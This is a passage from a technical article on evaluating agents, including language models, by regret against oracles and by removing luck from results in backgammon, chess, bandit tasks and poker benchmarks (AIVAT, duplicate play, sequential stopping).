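The third is the best play in hindsight, which makes the score depend on luck again. If it can choose an arm on every pull, it collects 80 on average, so an agent that always pulls the better arm appears to lose 20 on average without making a mistake. If two agents face the same payouts, the hindsight total is the same for both, so subtracting their winnings from it ranks them exactly as their winnings do.

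The gap between the first two oracles can be large. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent whose expected time per task can be calculated exactly. The agent averaged 32.96 minutes per task when a language model chose each move, while a controller with access to the hidden state averaged 18.82. A controller that had only the agent's observations, and tracked its beliefs about the rest, averaged 27.9. So at least 5 of the 14 minutes separating the language model from the controller with full access were avoidable, and up to 9 were due to the hidden information.

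Oracles also differ in the actions they can take. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) compares an investment oracle that can only switch between two fixed portfolios with one that can choose new weights for each market regime. Both know the regimes perfectly. If the first oracle gains little over a policy without that knowledge, the knowledge may still be valuable, because switching between two portfolios may be too limited a way to use it.

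### Realised and expected regret

The realised regret of a run is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the agent's decisions. Expected regret is the average of realised regret over all possible runs. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose each arm has an expected regret of 5, and its realised regret has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of its winnings is ten times as large.

Realised regret varies much more for agents that learn as they go, because early luck affects their later choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose 50 times between two peers of different quality in each of 30 runs. Most runs ended with nearly all the choices on one peer, sometimes the worse one, so a single run usually shows either almost no regret or almost the maximum. *DORA Explorer* (2026) therefore reports average regret together with the share of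 runs in which the agent never picks the best arm in the second half.

Giving every agent the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers, removes some of the remaining luck. If both agents in the two-armed example face the same payouts, their results differ only on the 50 pulls where they choose different arms, and the splitter finishes ahead 13% of the time instead of 21%. The evaluator can also use one random number on each pull to set both arms' payouts, so that the worse arm never pays out when the better one doesn't and the splitter can never finish ahead.

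Scoring by regret against an oracle works best when the agent's actions can't affect the random draws. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates a supply chain and generates all 26 weeks of port delays and demand surges before the agent starts, so the agent's orders affect how much each shock costs but not whether it happens.

### Error rates and luck totals in backgammon

Backgammon players have scored decisions this way for decades. Dice decide which moves are legal, and programs estimate a position's equity, the player's expected net winnings. The standard error rate is the Performance Rating (PR) of the program eXtreme Gammon:

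PR = 500 × total equity lost/number of unforced decisions

An average loss of 0.002 points per decision gives a PR of 1. A PR of 4 or lower earns a human player the title of Grand Master.

The programs also report a chance term for each roll, which is the position's value after the roll minus the average over all possible rolls. GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* marks a roll as lucky if it gains more than 0.3 points of equity. *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016) gives 0.08 as the usual threshold for a blunder, so one lucky roll can outweigh three blunders of that size.

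A result in a two-player game also depends on the opponent's mistakes. Zare (2000) writes the identity as

final − initial = net luck + net skill

where net skill is the difference between the two players' total errors.

*PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) reports error rates (PR) and head-to-head results for several backgammon programs. Each program's PR comes from 1,000 games of self-play. The head-to-head results come from 2 to 20 million games against PureTD and are in thousandths of a point per game.

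| Program | PR | Result against PureTD |
|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | – |
| PureTD with an earlier way of learning to double the stakes | 1.07 | −7.6 |
| Similar network with standard doubling formulas | 1.13 | −14.6 |
| GNU Backgammon, looking one turn ahead | 1.25 | −27.2 |
| Open Sage, no look-ahead | 2.11 | −79.5 |
| GNU Backgammon, no look-ahead | 2.21 | −85.2 |

The two columns rank the programs in the same order, although some adjacent programs have PRs too close to distinguish after 1,000 games. Ranking them by winnings alone would have taken far more games. The interval for the last program's result was about ±1.75 after 10 million games, so it would be about ±175 after 1,000, twice the gap between PureTD and that program. Their PR intervals, 0.76 to 0.84 and 2.12 to 2.30, are far apart.

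### Errors in the values

No program computes V* exactly for backgammon, so every error rate depends on an approximate value function. This biases the result in two ways. If two moves are equally good, small estimation errors will make one look better, and the program will penalize a player who picks the other, even though it is no worse. A program also finds no errors in its own moves, and few in the moves of players who evaluate positions similarly.

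GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* describes the program playing itself, with one side looking two turns ahead and the other not looking ahead. An error analysis without look-ahead makes the weaker side the favourite. Strong programs can also evaluate the same move very differently. In one position that Strehl describes, eXtreme Gammon rates a play as a blunder that loses at least 0.2 points, while long simulations with PureTD favour it by about 0.1.

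The remedy is to estimate the luck instead of the errors and subtract it from the actual result. The adjusted score is unbiased even if the value estimates are wrong. In the proof by Zinkevich and colleagues, each chance term is the value after an event minus the average value over all the events that could have happened, weighted by their true probabilities. This difference averages zero for any value function. The poker method AIVAT uses the same property.

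However, the average has to come from the same function that values the positions after the roll. Zare gives the example of a position that a program values at 0.2, although half the rolls lead to positions it values at 1 and half to positions it values at −1. If luck is measured from 0.2, it is +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2. Measuring it from 0, the average of the values after the roll, gives +1 or −1 and removes the bias.

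The two methods can disagree about who played better. Zare analysed a game in which the programs Jellyfish and Snowie played each other and Jellyfish won. Snowie's count of the errors put Snowie ahead by 0.8 percentage points of winning chances. On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss −1, Jellyfish's luck came to +0.865. Subtracting it from the win left +0.135, or 6.8 percentage points in Jellyfish's favour. Zare thought the luck-adjusted figure was probably further from the truth for this game, but its error would average out over many games, while the bias of the error count would not.

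The gap can also be large in games between people. In September 2025, a user of GNU Backgammon asked its mailing list about a match in which counting errors gave the winner an edge of 24.6 percentage points, while subtracting luck gave 10.2. Veldhuizen replied that the two methods would always agree only if the values were perfect, and that the program's default luck analysis is inaccurate because it doesn't look ahead. A deeper analysis makes the gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

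The error rate is the better choice for scoring agents much weaker than the program that evaluates their decisions, because it requires few games and its bias is small compared with the agents' mistakes. Agents near the program's level need to be scored by the luck-adjusted result.

### Loss per move in chess

Chess has no dice, so the chance terms are zero and the result depends only on the two players' errors. An engine, a program that analyses games, scores positions in pawns. A move's loss is the score after the best move minus the score after the move played. If the best move leads to +0.4 and the player's move to −0.1, the loss is 0.5 pawns, or 50 centipawns. Analysts average this loss over a game.

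The average is only a rough measure of regret. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a true error loses half a point or a full point, and most moves lose nothing. Losing 50 centipawns can matter a lot in a level position but not at all for a player who is a queen ahead. Converting the engine's scores to expected results before subtracting removes most of that distortion.

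Counting how often an agent finds the best move is even cruder, because it treats a slightly inferior move and a lost queen as equal mistakes. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) instead scores each model on 32 complete games against eight engines of different strengths. Its own model was rated more than 450 points above Gemini, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 94.6%. With so few games, a rating can be uncertain by 100 points or more, which matters when two models have similar ratings but not when the gap is this large.

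Games small enough to solve completely provide an exact standard for scoring decisions. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests language models on such games, using ones without chance or hidden information. The models fell short of optimal play regardless of the opponent, and changing how the game was presented made little difference.

### Language-model agents scored by regret

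Zhang's benchmark contains 60 time-travel puzzles, each small enough for a program to calculate V* and Q* at every step. All models face the same hidden worlds, 12 per puzzle. The dragon-head puzzle belongs to a group of 30 in which the agent should leave one record unread. Optimal play succeeds 90% of the time in this group, so the identity gives each model's luck as success − 90 + regret, in percentage points:

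| Model | Regret | Success | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.6 | 89 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.7 | 82 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.0 | 76 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2 | 67 | +1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.9 | 45 | 0 |

Outcome luck is small here because each model played 360 episodes, and ranking them by success alone gives the same order. Scoring by regret removes that luck, but the ranking can still depend on how the evaluator words the prompt. When Zhang paraphrased the rule about what the agent can change, Haiku's regret rose to 16.0 and Luna's fell to 11.8, which reversed their order. The other three models kept their places.

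*STOCKTAKE* compares total costs rather than individual decisions. Its oracle sees the same weekly reports as the agent and keeps exact probabilities for six hidden conditions, such as port congestion. A simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs sets the bottom of the scale:

skill score = (rule's cost − agent's cost)/(rule's cost − oracle's cost)

In one simulation, the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gave Sonnet a score of 0.26. Across all simulations, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23.

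These scores still include luck because they use actual outcomes, and in 33 of 196 runs an agent did better than the oracle. The oracle also has an advantage because it knows the true probabilities, while the agents get only a description in words. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 beat the simple rule in 42 and 40 of 50 simulations, compared with 28 for DeepSeek and 21 for Grok, so the top two are clearly better than the bottom two. The order within each pair is uncertain. DeepSeek has a lower average than Grok but a higher median, 0.15 compared with −0.08.

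Comparing the models with a fair oracle also helps show where they fail. All four models detected 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, so Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models differ mainly in how they act on the problems they detect.

Bandit benchmarks usually measure regret against the second kind of oracle, which knows the true payouts. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) uses three arms with payouts of 75, 50 and 25, and scales regret from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB1, a classical algorithm that balances trying arms with using the best one so far, scored 0.15, which is roughly the regret an agent incurs while finding out which arm is best. When the arms had meaningless labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 0.15, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.29.

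The labels mattered more than the choice of model. When the best arm was called "Highest", regret fell to 0.00 for Qwen, 0.04 for OLMo and 0.13 for Gemini. When the worst arm had that name, regret rose to 0.79 for Qwen and OLMo but only to 0.27 for Gemini. Qwen therefore ranks first of the three when the labels are accurate, but Gemini does when they are misleading. The payouts in this test had no randomness, so the reversal comes from the choice of tasks rather than luck in the rewards.

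The ranking also depended on the problem in two other studies. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), people, language models and classical algorithms all had low regret with two arms, but with four arms people did much better than the models and the algorithms. In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), the classical algorithm LinUCB beat the language-model methods when rewards were a linear function of numerical inputs, but it failed to learn in some problems where those methods did learn.

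### When no oracle is available

Most real tasks are too large to solve for an exact oracle, and substitutes can give misleading results. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) calculates exact oracles for games with few possible actions. For open-ended conversation, one of its reference policies is given the other speaker's type, and the benchmark keeps the best of five attempts. If the scores of equally good attempts are roughly normal, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. An agent as good as the reference policy would therefore appear to have regret.

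Evaluators can build a small version of the task and solve it exactly. Their model of the environment may not have to be perfect. In the simulated coding world, optimal planning with a language model's estimates of the probabilities took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as planning with the true probabilities. But a small version tests only the decisions its designer included, and an agent that does well on it may do badly on the full task. When evaluators can't build and solve a small version, they have to go back to repeated and paired runs or, in markets, to comparisons with random choices.

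### Weak opponents

In a game against an opponent, V* is normally calculated as if the opponent also plays perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this breaks even, while always playing paper wins every round. With V* calculated this way, every option has a value of zero, so the agent gets no credit for noticing the pattern. In other games, exploiting the opponent's pattern would count as an error even if it won.

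*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares language models' choices in card and dice games with a near-perfect reference strategy. It makes the same distinction, noting that the distance from that strategy doesn't measure the value lost against the actual opponent.

If the opponent is a fixed program, the evaluator can treat it as part of the environment and calculate the best response to it. Regret then measures skill against that opponent only, and an agent that has learned the opponent's weaknesses may do badly against another. If the opponent's strategy is unknown, the evaluator can report the agent's luck-adjusted winnings along with its regret against perfect play, which measures how hard the agent is to beat.

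### Regret in the states the agent reached

An agent's choices determine which decisions it faces later. Suppose agent X makes one error with a regret of 0.5, then makes 49 decisions that can't affect the outcome. Its average regret is 0.01 per decision. Agent Y makes ten decisions, each with a regret of 0.02. X looks twice as good per decision, but its total regret is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for Y.

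Total regret is the right measure of skill because the identity sums regret over the states the agent visits. If an agent steers toward easy positions, any value it gives up on the way adds to its regret, and if it gives up none, it has played well.

Averages per decision also depend on which decisions are counted. GNU Backgammon divides total error by the number of nontrivial decisions, while Snowie 4 divides it by the number of moves both players made. In about 300 matches, GNU's error rate was on average 1.4 times as high as Snowie's. Zare (2006), in *Normalizing Errors*, argues for including all moves rather than only the unforced ones. Either choice can work within one ranking if every agent is scored the same way.

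Total regret doesn't show how an agent would handle positions it avoids. To measure that, the evaluator can give every agent the same fixed set of positions and make a paired comparison of their regret on each one. The result applies only to that set, and an agent that chooses well from prepared positions may rarely reach good ones on its own.

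## Removing the luck of the deal from poker results

In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 bb/100, or nine big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands, a margin professionals consider huge. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues point out in *AIVAT* (2017) that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

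The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards follow in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. Players can bet all their chips, so a player can win or lose 100 big blinds or more on a single hand. In simulated matches by Burch and colleagues, the result of a hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a standard error of 4.6 bb/100 and a 95% margin of ±9.0, about the size of Claudico's loss.

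Smaller edges take far longer to detect. A strong professional wins around 5 bb/100, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). Detecting an edge of that size 80% of the time would take about 530,000 hands. The program Libratus beat professionals convincingly, by 14.7 bb/100, but the match required 120,000 hands over 20 days and a $200,000 prize pool, according to Li, Chen and Huang in *AV-AIVAT* (2026).

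Nobody can calculate exact values for a game this large, so evaluators can't score each decision by its true regret. They can still remove much of the luck from the results.

### Playing each deal twice

In duplicate poker, the two players play each deal twice, swapping seats and cards for the second play. Suppose the cards favour the first seat by 10 big blinds. If agent A wins 12 big blinds from that seat and loses 9 from the other, it averages +1.5 per hand, and the 10-blind advantage cancels out.

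The saving depends on how strongly the two results offset each other. If one hand has variance σ² and A's results on the two plays have a correlation of −ρ, then

variance of the pair's average = σ²(1 − ρ)/2

The average of two unrelated hands would have variance σ²/2. With ρ = 0.5, duplicate play halves the number of hands needed. The evaluator has to treat each pair as one result for the error bars to reflect this, because a formula that assumes independent hands gives too wide an interval.

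Duplicate play suits programs better than people. Zinkevich and colleagues note that nobody can clone a human player to sit in both seats, or make one reliably forget a deal. A language model can start the second play with an empty context, so it has no memory of the first.

Duplicate play leaves some luck in the results even if the whole deck is fixed in advance. A player may fold before the last card in one play of a deal, while in the other both players stay in and the last card decides a large pot. The first play then has nothing to cancel that card's effect. Luck also remains from the players' own random choices, such as whether to bluff.

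### Correcting for each card

A more precise approach is to estimate how much each card helped and subtract that amount from the result. The estimated luck is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that the evaluator subtracts to reduce variance.

Suppose a chance event has possible outcomes o with known probabilities p(o). Let u(o) be an estimate of how much the position is worth to the agent after each outcome, and E[u] the average of these estimates, weighted by the probabilities. When a particular outcome occurs, the evaluator adds

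correction = E[u] − u(observed)

to the agent's winnings. The average correction is

sum of p(o) × (E[u] − u(o)) = E[u] − E[u] = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 and the sum of p(o)u(o) is E[u] by definition. Each correction in a hand averages zero whatever happened earlier, so their total does too, and the corrected result has the same expected value as the raw one. The correction is the chance term from the return identity with its sign reversed and an estimate in place of the true value.

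As in backgammon, the estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose a good card and a bad card are equally likely, and the evaluator values them at +2 and −2, so E[u] is 0. The agent wins 3 with the good card and loses 1 with the bad one. The corrected results are 3 − 2 = 1 and −1 + 2 = 1, so one hand is enough to get the agent's true average of +1.

Now suppose the evaluator uses the wrong values, +1 and −1. The corrected results are 2 and 0, which still average +1 but have half the original spread. If the evaluator reverses the signs and values the good card at −2, the results become 5 and −3. The average is still +1, but the spread is twice the original.

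Wrong probabilities are a more serious problem than wrong values. If the evaluator uses the right values but wrongly sets the probability of the good card to 60%, E[u] is 0.4 and both corrected results are 1.4, so the estimate has no variance but is always wrong.

With the best scaling, a control variate reduces the variance to 1 − r² of its original value, where r is the correlation between the estimated luck and the raw result. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of 5.3, and a correlation of about 0.95 cuts it by a factor of 10.

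### DIVAT and MIVAT

DIVAT, which Zinkevich and colleagues tested in 2006, gets its values by assuming that both players bet by a simple rule based on hand strength. If one player's hand is in the 70th percentile and the other's is in the 90th, the rule predicts a bet, a raise and a call, so each player puts in two bets. The researchers had a program play itself in 70,000 hands of limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand, so an evaluator needs 5.7 times fewer hands.

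MIVAT, published in 2009, learns its values from past hands, so it doesn't need an expert's betting rule. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to about 62% in two-player limit hold'em, 23% in two-player no-limit and 18% in six-player limit. Without MIVAT, reaching the same precision would take up to about 7, 1.7 and 1.5 times as many hands, respectively. The reduction in no-limit is probably small because bet sizes depend on the players' choices as well as the cards.

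### Imaginary observations

If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, it can also average over other cards the player could have held. The opponent can't see the player's cards, so it would have acted the same way if the player had held different ones and made the same bets.

Suppose the player had an equal chance of holding a strong hand, which would win 10 big blinds, or a weak one, which would lose 10. Its strategy makes the observed bets with probability 0.9 when the hand is strong and 0.3 when it is weak. The evaluator replaces the actual result with

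(0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 10)/(0.9 + 0.3) = +5

and records +5 whichever hand the player really had. These alternative results are called imaginary observations. The evaluator can also include actions that would have ended the hand at once, such as folding to a bet that the player called, since the opponent would have had nothing left to decide.

### AIVAT

Neither of these methods removes the luck that arises when a player chooses at random between actions that continue the hand. Good poker requires some randomness, because an opponent can easily beat a player who always bluffs or never does. AIVAT treats the choices of a player with a known strategy as chance events and corrects for them in the same way as it does for the cards.

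For instance, suppose a player's strategy is to bluff 30% of the time in a certain position. In this hand the opponent is weak, so bluffing is worth +6 and checking is worth −2. The strategy's average value is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−2) = +0.4. If the player bluffs, the correction is 0.4 − 6 = −5.6, because the player happened to bluff when the opponent was weak. If the player checks, the correction is 0.4 − (−2) = +2.4.

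AIVAT combines these corrections with the ones for cards and with imaginary observations. It needs the strategy of only one player, and if the evaluator knows neither strategy, it reduces to MIVAT. Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em in which a program played itself:

| Method | Standard deviation of one hand (big blinds) | Saving in hands |
|---|---|---|
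| Raw winnings | 13.0 | – |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 1.5-fold |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 8.0 | 2.6-fold |
| AIVAT, one strategy known | 4.0 | 10-fold |

The reduction was also about tenfold when the same program played a much stronger one. At this level of noise, 80,000 hands would give a margin of about ±2.8 bb/100, and Claudico's loss would have been unmistakable. But the evaluators would have needed Claudico's action probabilities at every decision to make that correction.

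How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on how accurate its values are. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny game that a computer can solve, Burch and colleagues had nearly perfect values for a program playing itself, and AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, those values were less accurate and the cut was 75%. When AIVAT used both players' strategies in that match, the cut was only 69%, so knowing more about the players doesn't always help if the values assume a different style of play.

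The correction can turn a loss into an estimated win. Over 10,000 hands of six-player poker with professionals, the program Pluribus lost 7.0 bb/100 in actual chips (standard error 8.8), but its AIVAT score was a win of 4.8 bb/100 (standard error 2.5). The AIVAT score is significantly better than break-even at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but its two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 9.7.

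### Savings with language models

Recent tests of language models report larger reductions in variance. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that AIVAT reduces variance about 30-fold on the GTO Wizard platform, so 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000 without it. The 30-fold figure is relative to duplicate results, which are already less noisy than ordinary ones. *AV-AIVAT* reports a median 54-fold reduction across 15 versions of language-model agents and 71,439 hands. The original AIVAT paper used values from a very simplified version of poker that could not distinguish most card situations, and better values probably explain most of the improvement.

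The saving matters because models are expensive to run. In the PokerSkill tests, a hand cost about $0.07 with Claude Opus and $0.30 with GPT-5.5. At those rates, 5,000 hands cost $350 to $1,500, while 150,000 would cost $10,500 to $45,000.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities with which a language model would bet, call or fold in every position. GTO Wizard avoids this problem by using the known strategy of its own agent. The evaluator can then correct for the cards and for that agent's random choices without knowing the language model's strategy.

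### Testing the GTO Wizard ranking

GTO Wizard makes software for studying poker. In its benchmark, each model plays 5,000 hands against an agent called GTO Wizard AI. The agent approximates a Nash equilibrium, which is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, and each hand is a separate problem.

In the published figures, GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning won 29.1 bb/100 from a far stronger opponent. AIVAT reduces that to 5.5 by averaging over the cards that the known player could have held. It then subtracts the 9.6 that the model gained from lucky cards and the 13.8 it gained from its opponent's random actions. The resulting score is −17.8, though the rounded figures here add up to −17.9.

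| Model | Chips won (bb/100) | AIVAT score (bb/100) | Published ± | Standard deviation in appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
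| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −24.7 | −39.2 | 9.6 | 4.9 |

Ranked by chips, GPT-5.4 would be first and GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning sixth. Two models would also appear to beat a superhuman opponent.

Provost and colleagues describe the published ± as the standard deviation of the match, but for the Claude and Gemini models it is 1.96 times the standard deviation in the appendix, which makes it a 95% margin of error. For the GPT-5 models, it equals the appendix figure. Either the GPT-5 margins should be almost twice as wide, or the appendix lists margins for those models instead of standard deviations.

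The appendix figures may all be standard errors of the scores, or the GPT-5 figures may already be margins, but the main comparisons come out the same either way. The leader's 1.8-point advantage over GPT-5.4 has a 95% margin of ±9.4 under the first reading and ±4.8 under the second, so the results don't show which of the two models is better. The leader's 14.8-point advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear, with a margin of ±7.5 or ±5.4.

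The first five models in the table form one tier, meaning the data can't distinguish any of them from the leader. All three Gemini models are clearly worse than the leader, but the data can't distinguish Claude Opus 4.5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the wider margins, the top two models would each have to play about 280,000 hands to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 points between them. That would cost around $165,000 at the prices in the paper.

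The benchmark also includes an agent that always folds, which scored −64.6. Grok 4 scored −60.0 and GPT-4o was in the same range, so the results from 5,000 hands don't show that either plays better than the folding agent.

### Adding expert rules to the models

PokerSkill is a program that analyses each position and gives a language model the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. It also limits the model to reasonable actions. Li and colleagues tested it against GTO Wizard AI with at least 5,000 hands per version. In bb/100, with one standard error after the ±, the results were:

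| Agent | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules alone, no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both improved by about 2.3 standard errors, so the 95% intervals for their improvements exclude zero. Opus 4.7 improved by only 1.2 standard errors, so its interval includes zero. The ranking of the three models with PokerSkill is also unclear.

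The version without a language model plays the first action that the rules allow. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill beats it by 7.5 ± 5.6 points, which is good evidence that the model improves on the rules alone. The Claude models' advantages over the rules are too small to be clear.

Li and colleagues also conclude that these agents outperform Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018. Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 bb/100 in 2022. The comparison is indirect because the agents played GTO Wizard AI, not Slumbot, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed in the four years between the tests.

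### Testing the Game Arena ranking

Kaggle's Game Arena uses duplicate play without AIVAT. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played each other in pairs. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, for 20,000 hands, so each model played about 180,000 hands.

The models play in episodes of 100 hands. They can read the history of the episode, and after each hand they see both players' cards, which gives them a chance to adapt to each other. Hands in the same episode are therefore related, and the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole episodes. They then sorted the models into three groups:

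| Model | bb/100 | 95% interval | Published group | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 | Top | 1 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 | Top | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 | Top | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 | Middle | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 | Middle | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 to 12 | Middle | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 | Bottom | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 | Bottom | 5 |
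| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 | Bottom | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 | Bottom | 6 |

In the last column, a new tier starts whenever a model trails the current tier's leader by more than the 95% margin for that gap. GPT-5.2 is clearly the best and GPT-5 mini is clearly the worst. These are two of the firmest results, but the published groups don't show them. The boundary between the top and middle groups is weaker, because Opus 4.5 is only just separable from o3 and isn't separable from Grok 4.

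These intervals are no narrower than those for the leading models in the GTO Wizard test, which used 1/36 as many hands per model. The opponents and stack sizes were different, so the ratio doesn't exactly measure AIVAT's advantage over duplicate play, but the difference is large.

### Contests with few hands

The online contest PokerBattle had nine language models play about 3,800 hands each. If results varied as much per hand as in the simulated two-player matches, each model's score would have a margin of error of about ±41 bb/100. In Game Arena, only 66 points separate first place from ninth. A contest of PokerBattle's size can identify a very weak player, but luck would determine most of the ranking.

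*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Every model started each session with $1,000 in chips. Claude Opus 4.6 finished $15,730 ahead, followed by Grok 4 at $3,705, while Kimi K2 lost $12,558.

The standard error of a total is the standard deviation of one session times √50. For Claude, that is 715 × 7.07, or about $5,060, so its 95% interval runs from about $5,800 to $25,600. Claude's profit and Kimi's loss are therefore larger than chance would normally produce. The other five models' intervals all include zero, and Singla and colleagues call the middle of the table a statistical tie.

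Claude's lead over Grok is less certain than Claude's profit. The lead is $12,025, or about two standard errors if the two results are independent. But the chips one player wins come from the others at the table, so the results tend to move in opposite directions. With a typical negative correlation for a seven-player table, the lead is about 1.9 standard errors.

### A score against one opponent

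Even with the luck removed, a poker score measures skill only against the opponents in the test. Gemini 3 Pro beats Grok 4 by 30 points (±17) on the GTO Wizard Benchmark but loses to it by 42 points (about ±13) in Game Arena, and both differences are too large to be luck.

Grok 4's style may explain much of the reversal. After an opponent's opening raise, it reraised 57% of the time, far more than any other model in Game Arena. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its success mainly to exploiting weaker players, and GTO Wizard AI has few weaknesses to exploit. The tests also used different prompts and stack sizes, and only Game Arena let the models learn about their opponents.

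The GTO Wizard score also doesn't measure how easily an opponent could exploit the model. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust its strategy to its opponent, so only actions that lose value against near-perfect play lower the score. A model can choose sensible actions with the wrong frequencies and lose little or nothing to it.

Language models seem to make many mistakes of this kind. When GPT-5.3 is the second player to act before the shared cards are dealt, it re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent could exploit this by folding to its re-raises and betting more aggressively after its calls. The best possible opponent against GPT-5.3 would win at least as much from it as GTO Wizard AI does, and perhaps much more. To measure that weakness, an evaluator has to add opponents that adapt.

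### Values chosen after the results

The proof that corrections average zero fails if the evaluator chooses the values after seeing the hands. In the earlier card example, suppose the good card comes six times in ten hands. The raw average is 1.4. With values of +k and −k, the corrections add up to −6k + 4k, and the corrected average is

1.4 − 0.2k

The correct value, k = 2, gives the true average of 1. An evaluator who wants the agent to look like a loser can pick k = 12 and get −1. This manipulation is easy to spot when k is the only number to adjust, because the corrected results then jump between −9 and +11. But if the evaluator can choose a separate value for every position, they can shift the average while making the results look consistent.

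Kim and Sandholm did this deliberately with the 10,000 Pluribus hands, which involved 14 players including the program. They first tuned the values to minimize the variance. Every player then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They next tuned the values for statistical significance and could "prove" that each player was both a winner and a loser. The weakest of these 28 results had a p-value below 10⁻⁶³. They know of no published result that depends on this error and say that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

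Correcting for luck can add noise even when the values are tuned on separate hands. Kim and Sandholm also trained values on one part of the Pluribus data and applied them to the rest, which avoids the false significance. But each training set had only 1,000 hands, and the standard error rose from 8.8 bb/100 without the correction to 9.9 with it. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain values lowered it to 7.5. For the same precision, the weighted version needs 43% fewer hands than the unweighted one, but only 27% fewer than the raw results. The weighting can also introduce bias, which they estimated at 0.3 bb/100 in this case.

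The safest remedy is to fix the values before the match and publish them with the results. *AV-AIVAT* shows that if the values are updated during the match instead, the correction still averages zero as long as the values for each hand use only earlier hands. Before seeing an action, the evaluator must also decide whether to correct for it. Li and colleagues combine these conditions with rules for stopping a match early, which need their own safeguards.

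## Stopping an evaluation without inflating false positives

Poker hands played by language models are expensive, so an evaluator has good reason to check results as they arrive and stop once they look decisive. Doing this with an ordinary 95% confidence interval inflates the false positive rate, because the interval guarantees 95% coverage only if the evaluator checks it once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

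### Why the first favourable look misleads

Suppose two agents are equally good. At any one look at the results, a 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero 5% of the time. Each further look adds another chance of a false positive, and an evaluator who stops at the first one never plays the hands that would have corrected it. With equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8% for two looks, 14% for five, and 19% for ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

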